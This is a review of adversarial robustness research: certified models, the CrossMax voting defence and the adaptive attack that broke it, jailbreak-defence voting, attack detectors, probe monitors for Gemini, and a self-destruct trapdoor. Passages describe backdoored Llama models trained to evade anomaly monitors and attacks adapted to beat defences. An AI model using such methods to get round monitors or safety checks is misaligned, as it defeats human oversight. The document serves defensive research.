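*DriveZero* (2026) tested a much smaller disturbance, the rounding caused by converting a vision model for self-driving cars from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. With query-key normalisation, the largest attention score was 5,125 and the average error in the outputs was 0.032, compared with 995 and 0.004 with QK-Clip. Lower scores seem to have made the model less sensitive to rounding, but rounding errors are not chosen to exploit a model's weaknesses, as an attacker's changes would be.

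*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect some benefit. It argues that when attention scores are large, a small change can suddenly switch attention from one token to another, while smaller scores make the transition smoother. This smoothing might also make it harder for a model to pick out the one word that matters in a long prompt.

### Certified models in 2026

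Brau and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that no transformer had a certified radius comparable to those of convolutional networks. Earlier attempts had faced the same trade-off as Newhouse and colleagues. *CertViT* (2023) reports that simply forcing a low sensitivity bound on a vision transformer left both clean and certified accuracy very low. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) found that transformers with bounded attention did no better than certified residual networks.

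The largest recent gains came from removing attention. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents image classifiers with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 1. They replace attention with an operation that shifts some features between neighbouring parts of the image, and their weight matrices can rotate or reflect a vector but cannot stretch it.

On ImageNet, the larger model classified 41.0% of images correctly, and 22.4% were certified as both correct and robust to any change with a total length of 1. The previous best certified result in the paper's comparison was 14.2%. A version trained for a smaller change length, 36/255, classified 57.0% of images correctly and had 41.2% certified.

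Even the larger radius covers only slight changes. A total change of 1, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by about two-thirds of a brightness step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. However, Hu and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving as they widened the models, so the limits of this approach are not yet clear.

For transformers that keep attention, the main advance was theoretical. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) introduces attention and feed-forward blocks that stay within a Lipschitz bound by construction, and proves that transformers built from them can approximate a broad class of functions with limited sensitivity, for inputs of any length. This makes it less likely that bounded attention is inherently too weak. But the proof does not show that training can find good models,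 or that a model with a low bound can predict text accurately. A good language model must sometimes react strongly to a small edit, because a single word such as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

A guarantee for part of a model is easier to obtain. *WARP* (2026) describes a method for correcting a text transformer's mistakes by adjusting weights near the output. For each corrected example, it certifies a radius around the activations at an inner layer, using only the few operations after that layer. This limits the damage from a small direct change to those activations, but an attacker who changes the text could still produce a larger shift in the earlier layers. *BlockCert* (2025) reports local bounds for selected feed-forward blocks in TinyLlama, a chatbot with 1.1 billion parameters, but could not prove a bound of 1 for every block.

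Even a sound theorem can fail in software. Brau and colleagues describe serious flaws in a widely used certification program. In one demonstration, it certified a model as robust on 98.42% of handwritten digits even though attacks succeeded within the distance it had certified as safe. Another common problem is that the standard method for estimating a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a K that is too small and a radius that is too large.

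For text, it may be most suitable to state the guarantee as a number of edits instead of a distance between vectors. Brau and colleagues describe a classifier that can certify, in a single run, how many insertions, deletions or substitutions can be made without changing its answer. This would directly cover typos and small substitutions, but a jailbreak that rewrites the whole prompt would far exceed the certified number of edits.

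## Voting across layers: the CrossMax defence and the attack that broke it

An ensemble can limit the damage from an internal shift without limiting the shift. If a disturbance corrupts only some of a network's layers, predictions from the others may still be correct and outvote the corrupted ones. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, used this idea to defend image classifiers, attaching classifiers to many layers of one network and combining their results with a voting rule called CrossMax. The defence is now mainly of historical interest, because an attack designed for it removed most of its apparent robustness. Nearly all the tests used ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, so the results are only indirect evidence about transformers.

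### Intermediate layers during an attack

Fort and Lakshminarayanan started with ResNet152, a 152-layer network already trained on the photo collection ImageNet, and trained it further on CIFAR-10. They then froze its weights and fitted a linear probe to each of many layers. A linear probe is a small classifier that scores each class with a weighted sum of one layer's activations.

Next, they altered 128 images by up to 8/255 per pixel so that the full network mislabelled them. Probes on most layers stayed nearly as accurate as before, and the attacker's chosen class became likely only in the last few layers. For example, when the network labelled a dog as a car, its middle-layer activations were still typical of a dog. Fort also presented this result in a workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*.

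In a second experiment, they attacked the probes one layer at a time. The attacked probe's accuracy fell to zero, but the damage mostly stayed in nearby layers. Attacks on early layers left the middle and late layers largely correct, and vice versa. This is somewhat surprising because ResNets, like transformers, have residual connections, so a disturbance in an early layer could reach every later one. *Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing* describes a related pattern in models based on CLIP, which matches images with captions. Attacks changed the readings of probes for simple concepts such as colour only in later layers.

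These results come from ordinary attacks, which search for a change that alters the final answer, not one that disturbs the middle of the network. They therefore don't show that intermediate layers are hard to fool. Fort and Lakshminarayanan succeeded when they targeted a middle layer. Three years earlier, *LAFEAT* had used intermediate features to strengthen attacks and concluded that those features were themselves vulnerable. The defence therefore depends on whether one small change to an image can mislead enough layers at once.

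### Noisy copies at four resolutions

The defence also changes the network's input. It shrinks each 32 by 32 pixel image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, enlarges the copies to the original size and stacks all four versions, so the input has 12 colour channels instead of three. Each version gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this idea from the tiny involuntary movements of the eye, which give the brain many slightly different views of an object. Lowering the resolution should remove some adversarial noise. If each pixel in the smallest copy averages a block of 64 original pixels, a pattern that brightens half of them and darkens the other half by the same amount cancels out. An attacker therefore has to find changes that also survive at the coarser scales.

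### How CrossMax combines scores

The usual way to combine classifiers is to average their scores, but a single extreme score can then decide the result. Suppose three predictors score two classes as (4, 1), (3, 2) and (0, 50). The first two give the first class a higher score, but the averages are 2.3 and 17.7, so the second class wins. An attacker could therefore change the result by making one predictor's score extreme enough.

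CrossMax takes three steps:

1. From each predictor's scores, subtract that predictor's highest score. This gives (0, −3), (0, −1) and (−50, 0).
2. From each class's results, subtract the highest result that any predictor gave that class. Both of these are already 0, so nothing changes.
3. Take the median for each class. The medians are 0 and −1, so the first class wins.

In this example, the median alone would have picked the first class, since the medians of the original scores are 3 and 2. The second subtraction changes a class's scores only when no predictor ranks that class first. If the third predictor's scores were (5, 1), the second class's best result after step 1 would be −1. Step 2 would then raise all its results by 1, and the final scores would be 0 and −2 instead of 0 and −3.

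Step 2 compares each class with its own best result, which favours classes that score consistently. But if all predictors gave exactly the same scores, every result would become zero and CrossMax could not choose a class.

Using both subtractions raised robust accuracy from 4% to 22% in a test with ten separately trained ResNets under an attack of 4/255 per pixel. Using only the first left it at 4%, and using both in reverse order reduced it to zero.

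Early layers are less accurate than late ones, so for a self-ensemble Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the median with the third-highest result. No result can exceed 0 after the subtractions, and a class reaches 0 if at least three layers rank it first. If an attacker makes three layers rank the wrong class first but three others still rank the true class first, the two classes tie. To win outright, the attacker must leave no more than two layers ranking the true class first. This requirement seems demanding, but a small change to the image may still be enough to meet it.

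### Results under the standard attack

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with a version of AutoAttack intended for classifiers that use randomness. The table gives results, in per cent, for a ResNet152 that was not trained on attacked images, when the attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| System | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: robust | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: robust |
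|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with four resolutions | 89.2 | 41.4 | 65.7 | 25.0 |
| Vote across its layers | 87.1 | 53.1 | 65.7 | 46.3 |
| Vote across three saved versions of the network | 91.1 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 47.7 |
| Vote across three such layer ensembles | 90.2 | 71.9 | 67.7 | 48.2 |

The paper's main claim, about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, comes from the last row. The best published defences at the time scored 73.7% and 42.7%, and they relied on heavy training with attacked images. Adding a little of that training raised the new defence's scores to 78.1% and 51.3%.

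Voting across layers contributed less to the headline figures than the paper's emphasis implies. Three saved versions of the network, without any votes from intermediate layers, did almost as well as three ensembles of layers. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so the difference there is five images, which could easily be due to chance.

The third row should also have raised doubts. Its three networks came from the last three rounds of one training run, so they should share most of their weaknesses. Yet combining them raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 68%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan called the size of this gain somewhat surprising. It could have come from differences in the networks' errors, or from the voting rule making the attack's search less effective.

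The same results include lower figures for the best system, 68.8% and 37.3%, after the last attack in the sequence. The headline numbers probably come from classifying the attacked images once more with fresh noise, which changed some wrong answers back to right ones. An attacker who can submit an image repeatedly needs only one wrong answer, so the lower figures are more relevant in that case.

### Gradient masking

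Most strong attacks on image classifiers use gradients. A gradient has one number per pixel, which is how fast the classifier's error would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attack changes every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error, computes a new gradient and repeats. After each step, it reduces any pixel change that exceeds the allowed amount.

This search works only if the effects of small changes give some indication of what larger ones would do. Suppose the error stays at 0 until a pixel rises by 0.02, then jumps to 1. The gradient at the starting point is zero, so it gives the attack no direction to follow, even though a change of 0.02 would succeed. A defence that produces such flat regions will score well against the attack without being any more robust.

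CrossMax produces uninformative gradients by design. In the example where three predictors score two classes (4, 1), (3, 2) and (0, 50), the first class's final score is exactly 0 and stays there as long as two predictors rank that class first, so its gradient is zero. The second class's final score of −1 comes entirely from the second predictor, so its gradient contains no information about how to change the other two. With more predictors, raising one score soon makes the final score depend on a different predictor, and the gradient changes abruptly.

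Fort and Lakshminarayanan regarded this as a strength. They compared the rule to a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest price, and described the attacker's task as a game of cat and mouse. But changing the decisive predictor hinders only an attacker who follows the gradient. There may still be images close to the original that mislead most of the layers.

The random noise adds to the problem because each run draws different noise and shifts, so a gradient from one run may point in a poor direction for the next. The version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers averages the gradient over several runs, which helps with the noise but not with the flat regions.

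Attacks that don't use gradients are a sensible extra check. The full AutoAttack suite includes one, but the headline results came from a version with only two attacks, both gradient-based. Even a gradient-free attack might have missed the weakness, since *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) warns that such attacks can be weak against randomised ensembles that mask gradients.

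Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested for masking in one CIFAR-100 model by replacing the final selection step with a simple average. Robust accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1% with both subtractions in place, and was 40.6% without them. They expected masking to cause a much larger drop, so they concluded that it was very unlikely. However, every version kept the noisy input, so the comparison could not rule out masking by the noise.

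### The re-evaluation and its bug

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, attacked the defence with methods adapted to it. In their corrected results from February 2025, robust accuracy was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under the standard attack, but fell to 10.9% and 13.6% under adaptive attacks. They attributed the difference to gradient masking.

An attacker can get around this kind of masking by averaging the gradient over many more random draws or restarting the search from many points. The attacker can also search on a smoother stand-in for the defence. For example, replacing CrossMax with a simple average during the search lets every layer contribute to the gradient. The attacker then checks whether the resulting image also defeats the real voting rule.

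The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, reported robust accuracy near zero, which was too low. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explained why. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and correctly limited the change within each round to 8/255 per pixel, but it measured that change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. When Fort ran the code, the total change reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, more than half the full brightness range.

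Zhang confirmed the error in an email to Fort on 10 December 2024, and a colleague, Florian Tramèr, acknowledged it publicly two days later. The corrected attack still removed more than four-fifths of the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and more than two-thirds on CIFAR-100.

Fort objected that Zhang and colleagues had tested a weak demonstration version from a public notebook. With classifiers on all 54 layers used in the original paper, Fort measured a robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 under a correctly limited adaptive attack. This preliminary figure is less than half of what the original paper claimed for the same dataset, and about half of what the best conventional defence had achieved.

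Fort also questioned whether every successful attack should count as a failure. At a lecture in Lausanne, Fort showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people chose the same wrong classes as the attacked model, mistaking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If an attack also changes what people see in an image, the classifier's new answer is arguably reasonable. But two selected images can't show how often this happens, and CIFAR images are so small that people may find them ambiguous even before an attack.

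The defence retained modest robustness, whereas an ordinary network usually has almost none under attacks of this size. The finding about intermediate layers also still holds for attacks aimed only at the final answer. Both adaptive results are upper limits on the defence's robustness. The score was higher on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset, which may mean that a better attack would lower at least that figure.

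### Lessons for testing

Two simple checks can expose a misleading result. If a tester allows ever larger changes to an image, accuracy should eventually fall to zero, because an unlimited attacker could replace a dog with a car. If it does not, the attack is failing to find changes that would fool the model. An attack built on another network should also do no better than one with full access to the defended model. If it does, the full-access attack is probably following poor gradients.

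Comparing each finished image with the original and recording the largest change to any pixel would have revealed the bug immediately.

Errors can also favour a defence. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a bug in the test code for a defence accepted at a leading security conference. Changing one line reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%. That error could be found because the code was public, and Fort found the one in the re-evaluation because he had access to the attackers' private code.

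Fort and Lakshminarayanan also offered evidence besides accuracy. When they allowed changes of up to 128/255, attacks on their model produced recognisable pictures, such as an elephant turned green and spiky to resemble a dinosaur. They suggested that models whose attacks look meaningful to people will also be robust. The re-evaluation counts against using this as a test of robustness, since attacks on the defence did look meaningful and it still failed on most images at 8/255.

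Good performance on random noise doesn't show much either. In the essay *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision*, Fort points out that adversarial inputs can exist in huge numbers and still be almost impossible to find by chance.

### What a vote can and cannot add

Earlier ensembles had a similar history. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) describes a network that adds random noise between its layers and takes a vote over repeated runs. Under weak attacks, accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher with 50 runs than with one, but under strong attacks it was lower. The paper suggests that the strong attacks made most runs wrong. Philippon and Gagné wrote in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) that most ensemble defences remained vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

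Averaging does come with a guarantee, though a weak one. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* states that when several language models average their next-token probabilities,

D(ensemble on x, ensemble on x′) ≤ average of D(model j on x, model j on x′)

where D measures the distance between two sets of probabilities and x′ is the altered input. If an attack shifts three models by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the ensemble shifts by at most 0.3. If it shifts all three by 0.7, the ensemble may shift by 0.7 too. The guarantee protects against one bad member but not against a shared weakness.

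One weak member can undermine an ensemble that combines activations instead of final probabilities. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models that read images through several vision encoders at once. Their robustness depended on the weakest encoder, including when the attack targeted the whole set, so adding a robust encoder does not make up for keeping a fragile one.

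Researchers still disagree about how to combine members. *E-SMAD* (2026) averages the scores of several image classifiers and argues that this preserves information about confidence that a majority vote would discard. Extreme scores can distort an average, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan worried, but averaging also lets gradients reach every member, so a standard attack measures its robustness more accurately. In their test with ten ordinary ResNets, the average's robust accuracy fell to about zero at 8/255. The average may look worse than CrossMax partly because the attack had better access to its members' gradients.

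Another approach gives each network in the ensemble a different task. Philippon and Gagné studied ensembles in which each class has a binary code and each network predicts one digit. The ensemble picks the class whose code is closest to the predicted digits. If every pair of codes differs in at least five places, two wrong digits cannot change the answer. These ensembles withstood adaptive attacks better than ordinary ones, and training on attacked images improved them further. An attacker can still change the answer by altering enough digits, so the networks must not all fail on the same input.

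### Layer voting in transformers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran one small transformer test, in which they attached classifiers to the layers of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and attacked the ensemble. CrossMax kept some robustness at a perturbation size of 5/255, while averaging the classifiers' outputs or using the final layer alone left none at around 3/255. The test did not use an attack designed to get around CrossMax, so gradient masking could account for the difference.

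A simpler version of the idea had already appeared in medicine. *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification* (2022) adds small classifiers to a transformer's early blocks and takes a majority vote with the final classifier. It also suggests choosing some of the early classifiers at random, to hinder an attacker who knows them all. According to *On enhancing the robustness of Vision Transformers* (2023), SEViT was tested on chest X-rays and retinal images against attackers who knew the model but not the defence. Those tests don't show whether it would withstand attackers who also know the defence, the kind that broke CrossMax.

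Researchers adopted layer voting in language models for speed. *BERT Loses Patience* (2020) introduced a version of BERT that stops computing once several successive layers give the same answer. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that this also improved robustness to attacks, which the method's developers credited to the ensemble effect. It also describes a later method that stops when one class has enough votes, but notes that classifiers on BERT's first few layers can be unreliable. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (2023) attacked three models of this kind by altering their input so that they could not stop early. An attacker who can prevent the layers from agreeing can remove the speed advantage, whether or not the answer changes.

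No published work appears to have tested layer voting in a current large language model against an adaptive attack. Recent research on the internals of these models gives mixed evidence about whether it would help. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that switches it from English to French after three Latin words. The trigger's signal travels through the middle layers in a direction unrelated to the one that normally indicates language, and only the final layer turns it into French. Classifiers on the middle layers might therefore still predict English and outvote the one on the final layer, although Kulumba and colleagues did not test this.

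The opposite can also happen, with later layers correcting errors from earlier ones. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) reports attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that describes images, that corrupted the internal representation of the image without changing the answer. The language part of the model suppressed the corrupted signal for some images and amplified it for others. Where later layers had corrected the error, letting earlier layers vote could bring it back.

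### Voting over altered copies

Most recent voting defences for transformers compare several altered copies of an input instead of several layers. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) averages CLIP's scores over several versions of an image as one part of its defence. The defence raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.7% to 59.2%. The attack used ten steps and changed each pixel by at most 1/255, one-eighth of the limit in the CrossMax tests, so this result is not comparable with CrossMax's.

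*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that robust accuracy on a set of texture images, with a limit of 4/255, rose from 10.3% with one copy to 19.4% with two and 47.2% with four. Using 8 to 32 copies brought no clear improvement and made the model slower. The pattern could reflect a real gain in robustness, but random copies could also produce it by making the gradient harder to follow, as the noisy input did in CrossMax.

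For text, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a defence that makes several altered copies of a prompt, answers each one, and returns a refusal or a compliant answer, whichever is in the majority. The defence blocked every instance of the fixed attack it was designed for, which appends a string of tokens to a request. Small changes to the string often stop the attack from working, so most copies lead to a refusal.

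Attacks that searched for prompts with the defence in place did much better. In one set of tests, prompts found this way succeeded on 60% of harmful requests against the defended model and 74% against the undefended one. In another set, the vote may have helped the attacks. Of 100 harmful requests, 23 succeeded only with the defence and 12 only without it, though this difference could be due to chance. The paper gives a plausible mechanism for this, in which small changes to a prompt weaken the model's tendency to refuse, so most copies lead to compliance and the vote selects a harmful answer.

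Testing such defences fairly is harder for language models than for image classifiers, because a jailbreak can be any text and someone has to judge whether the reply is harmful. Image attacks have a set limit on how far each pixel can change, and a wrong answer is easy to identify. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judges sometimes make fair comparisons impossible. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) adds that much of the evidence for prompt-injection defences that need no retraining comes from fixed sets of prompts, and that many defences failed once attackers could adapt.

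## Checks that flag or stop an input

Layers can vote on an answer, and disagreement between them can also be used to flag an input. CrossMax tries to work out the right answer and activation capping repairs the activation, but a check that only flags an input or stops the model doesn't need to do either. The drawback is false alarms. The check's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. Making the check more sensitive raises both rates.

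### Disagreement between early and late blocks

The Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) combines the votes of its final classifier and several early classifiers, which read the vectors for individual image patches. It also uses disagreement between the early classifiers and the final one to flag possible attacks. This check is based on the observation that attacks moved activations much further in the last blocks than in the first. If an attack changes the final answer but leaves the early blocks mostly intact, the early classifiers should disagree with the final one.

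Each classifier gives a probability for every class. *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification* measures the disagreement between two sets of probabilities, p and q, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = sum over classes c of p_c × ln(p_c / q_c)

This is zero when p and q are identical. The consistency score is the square root of the sum of D² over all pairs of classifiers, with each pair counted in both orders. A score above a threshold τ raises the alarm.

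For example, suppose there is only one early classifier besides the final one, and the two classes are "tuberculosis" and "normal". If the early classifier gives tuberculosis 80% and the final one gives it 90%, the score is about 0.06. If the early classifier gives it only 10% and the final one still gives it 90%, the score is about 2.5.

The researchers report AUROC for their tests on chest X-rays and retinal images. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For images that had fooled the original transformer, AUROC averaged 0.93 over four multi-step attacks. For the single-step fast gradient sign method on retinal images, it was 0.76. Detection was worse for very small changes to an image, but many of those changes had not fooled the transformer.

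False alarms could be a particular problem on retinal images. SEViT's majority vote lowered accuracy on clean retinal images from 97.6% to 85.6%, so the early classifiers must often have disagreed with a correct final answer. These disagreements would also raise the consistency score. Using the score only as an alarm would at least preserve the transformer's answer for every unflagged image.

The researchers left the case of an attacker who also knew about the added classifiers to future work, and follow-up studies did not address this case either. Imam, Almakky and colleagues (2023), in *SEDA*, repeated the voting test with three standard attacks. With three added classifiers, accuracy on X-rays under the strongest attack was 81.3%, compared with 23.8% for the transformer alone. Their main concern was the size of the added classifiers. Each has about 625 million parameters, compared with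 86 million for the transformer, according to *On enhancing the robustness of Vision Transformers*. Imam and colleagues replaced three of them with convolutional networks that had 3 million parameters in total, and accuracy under the same attack rose to 84.9%.

There appears to be no published test of SEViT against an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker could search for an image change that misleads both the early classifiers and the final one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan succeeded in directly attacking middle layers, which suggests that this is feasible.

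*ViTGuard* (2024) tested a related detector against an attacker who knew how it worked. The detector hides random parts of an image, reconstructs them, and compares the transformer's internal state on the original and the reconstruction. The attacker tried to change the label while keeping the two states similar. On CIFAR-100, the attack succeeded 55.8% of the time without the detector, 24.3% with the detector set to a 1% false alarm rate, and 6.7% at a 5% rate. The paper concludes that the attack failed, but almost a quarter of attempts succeeded at the 1% false alarm rate. The random hiding also makes the attacker's search harder, so a better search might succeed more often.

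### Anomaly detectors for backdoored language models

A check for language models can look for unusual internal states without any examples of attacks. Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *SafetyNet*, trained several anomaly detectors on ordinary inputs to two backdoored models, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. A trigger word in the prompt made these models produce harmful text. SafetyNet combines four detectors, each of which measures a different kind of departure from normal:

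- Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector is from the average, allowing for how its coordinates usually vary together. If two coordinates normally rise and fall together, (3, 3) may be ordinary and (3, −3) very unusual.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) rebuilds a vector from the main directions of variation in ordinary data and measures the error.
- An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a vector and rebuilds it. Its error can reveal departures from curved patterns that PCA would miss.
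- A variational autoencoder (VAE) does the same but adds randomness to the compressed version.

SafetyNet flags an input if any detector does. The researchers applied it separately to attention patterns, which record how much each token attends to the others, and to the activations of the prompt's last token. The table gives the percentage of triggered prompts that each detector caught, which the paper calls accuracy even though it ignores false alarms.

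| Model and signal | PCA | VAE | Mahalanobis | Autoencoder | Any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, attention | 93 | 35 | 91 | 78 | 97 |
| Llama-2, activations | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3, attention | 19 | 3 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3, activations | 4 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The combination caught more than the best single detector only on Llama-2's attention patterns, by 4 percentage points. In the other three cases, at least one detector already caught everything. The combination's AUROC was lower than the best single detector's in all four cases. On Llama-2's attention patterns, it was 0.81, compared with 0.87 for the best single detector, which suggests that the extra detections came with many more false alarms.

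These figures set a minimum for the false alarm rate. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. If a check has detection rate t and false alarm rate f, the curve stays at or above t everywhere to the right of f, so the area is at least t(1 − f). Rearranging gives

f ≥ 1 − AUROC/t

For the combination on Llama-2's attention patterns, the false-positive rate f must be at least 1 − 0.81/0.97, or about 16%. On Llama-3's activations, where the AUROC was 0.66, it must be at least 34%. Both bounds assume that the AUROC and the detection rate come from the same test inputs. Either rate would be far too high for a public chatbot.

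Chaudhary and Barez also tested models trained to evade monitoring. In one test, they trained each model to keep its backdoor while producing similar attention patterns on triggered and ordinary prompts. The autoencoder's detection rate on Llama-3's activations then fell from 100% to 17%, and the VAE's from 92% to 17%. Mahalanobis distance still caught every triggered prompt, so the combination did too. In a second test, they trained the models to give triggered and ordinary inputs the same reconstruction error in an autoencoder. This had little effect on most detectors, perhaps because they then trained a new autoencoder on the altered model.

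Neither test trained a model against all the detectors at once. An attacker who knows about SafetyNet would probably do that and focus especially on Mahalanobis distance. The detectors also respond to anything unusual, whether or not it is harmful, so a prompt in a rare language or an odd format might trigger them if the training sample contained nothing like it.

### Monitors for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on labelled examples of misuse to detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), read activations from a middle layer. Gemini computes these activations anyway, so a probe needs less than one ten-thousandth of the compute that a second language model would need to judge the prompt.

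The probes were trained almost entirely on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. Some test prompts contained close to a million tokens, most of them computer code, with a harmful request at the beginning, at the end or in between. The table compares, in percentages, the results of several probes with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given written instructions to classify the prompt. "Rewritten attacks" are short harmful requests that another Gemini model had turned into stories.

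| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
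| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

The first probe fails because it averages across tokens. A harmful request of 100 tokens is only 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly changes the average score. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens can still dilute the signal.

Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids dilution but causes false alarms, because a longer prompt has more ordinary passages that could score high by chance. The second probe flagged 13.6% of long ordinary prompts for this reason. It also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. The researchers' preferred probe averages scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed few long attacks and flagged few long ordinary prompts, even though its training data contained no long examples.

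It still missed a quarter of multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful purpose becomes clear only over several messages. The training data included just 41 such conversations, so more examples might help.

Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. The system accepts prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Flash. The cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. At the point of lowest error, it sent 8% of prompts to Flash according to the paper's main text, but about 3% according to an appendix.

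The overall error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash alone scored 2.04% on this measure, and the preferred probe alone scored 2.64%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the saving in cost is better established than the gain in accuracy. Still, a probe and a general language model plausibly complement each other, because the language model is better at recognising attacks unlike those in the probe's training data.

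Google drew on these findings for monitors it has deployed in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their own attacker was fairly weak, since ten rounds of feedback helped it less than ten independent attempts would have. A determined attacker could therefore probably push the already high miss rates on rewritten attacks even higher.

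### Stopping a model by overflow

A developer can also build the stop into the model's weights. Katz, Alon and colleagues altered one attention head so that harmful prompts produce a number too large for the computer to store (*Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor*, EACL 2026).

The models in the study use a 16-bit format whose largest value is about 3.39 × 10^38. A calculation that exceeds this limit returns infinity, which later steps turn into NaN, an invalid value that some bit flips also produce. The NaN spreads until the software tries to choose a token from invalid probabilities and reports an error.

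The method has three steps:

1. Record activations at one layer for 500 harmless prompts, and find directions in which those activations have almost no component.
2. Among these directions, choose the ones along which 260 harmful prompts have the largest components.
3. Build a matrix W′ that reads the chosen directions and multiplies them by a huge factor, and add it to the head's query and key weights.

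For an activation h, the altered query and key are

q = h(W_q + W′) and k = h(W_k + W′)

On a harmless prompt, hW′ should be close to zero, so the head works as before. Suppose a harmful prompt has a component of 2 along a chosen direction and W′ multiplies it by 10^19. The query and the key each gain 2 × 10^19, and their product is 4 × 10^38, which overflows. With a component of 1, the product would be 10^38, which would not overflow. The model would keep running, but the large score would make the head put all its attention on one token. A prompt near the boundary could therefore get a slightly distorted answer without any warning.

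Katz and colleagues tested the method on ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows seven of them. Attack success is the average over four sets of attacks, and the other figures are averages over four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions, with 100 questions from each. The table gives all figures as percentages, before and after the change.

| Model | Attack success | Ordinary questions refused | Correct answers |
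|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.8 → 8.3 | 0.5 → 3.8 | 70.0 → 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.3 → 4.3 | 0 → 12.8 | 80.8 → 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.5 → 4.5 | 2.3 → 3.5 | 83.0 → 83.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8 → 6.3 | 2.0 → 20.8 | 7.3 → 11.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 → 11.8 | 0 → 0.5 | 27.0 → 27.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.3 → 2.0 | 0 → 6.0 | 81.0 → 77.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 10.8 → 6.5 | 0 → 0 | 61.3 → 79.0 |

Across all ten models, the average attack success rate fell from about 20% to 6%. In eight of them, the method matched or beat all four rival defences tested. It adds no computation.

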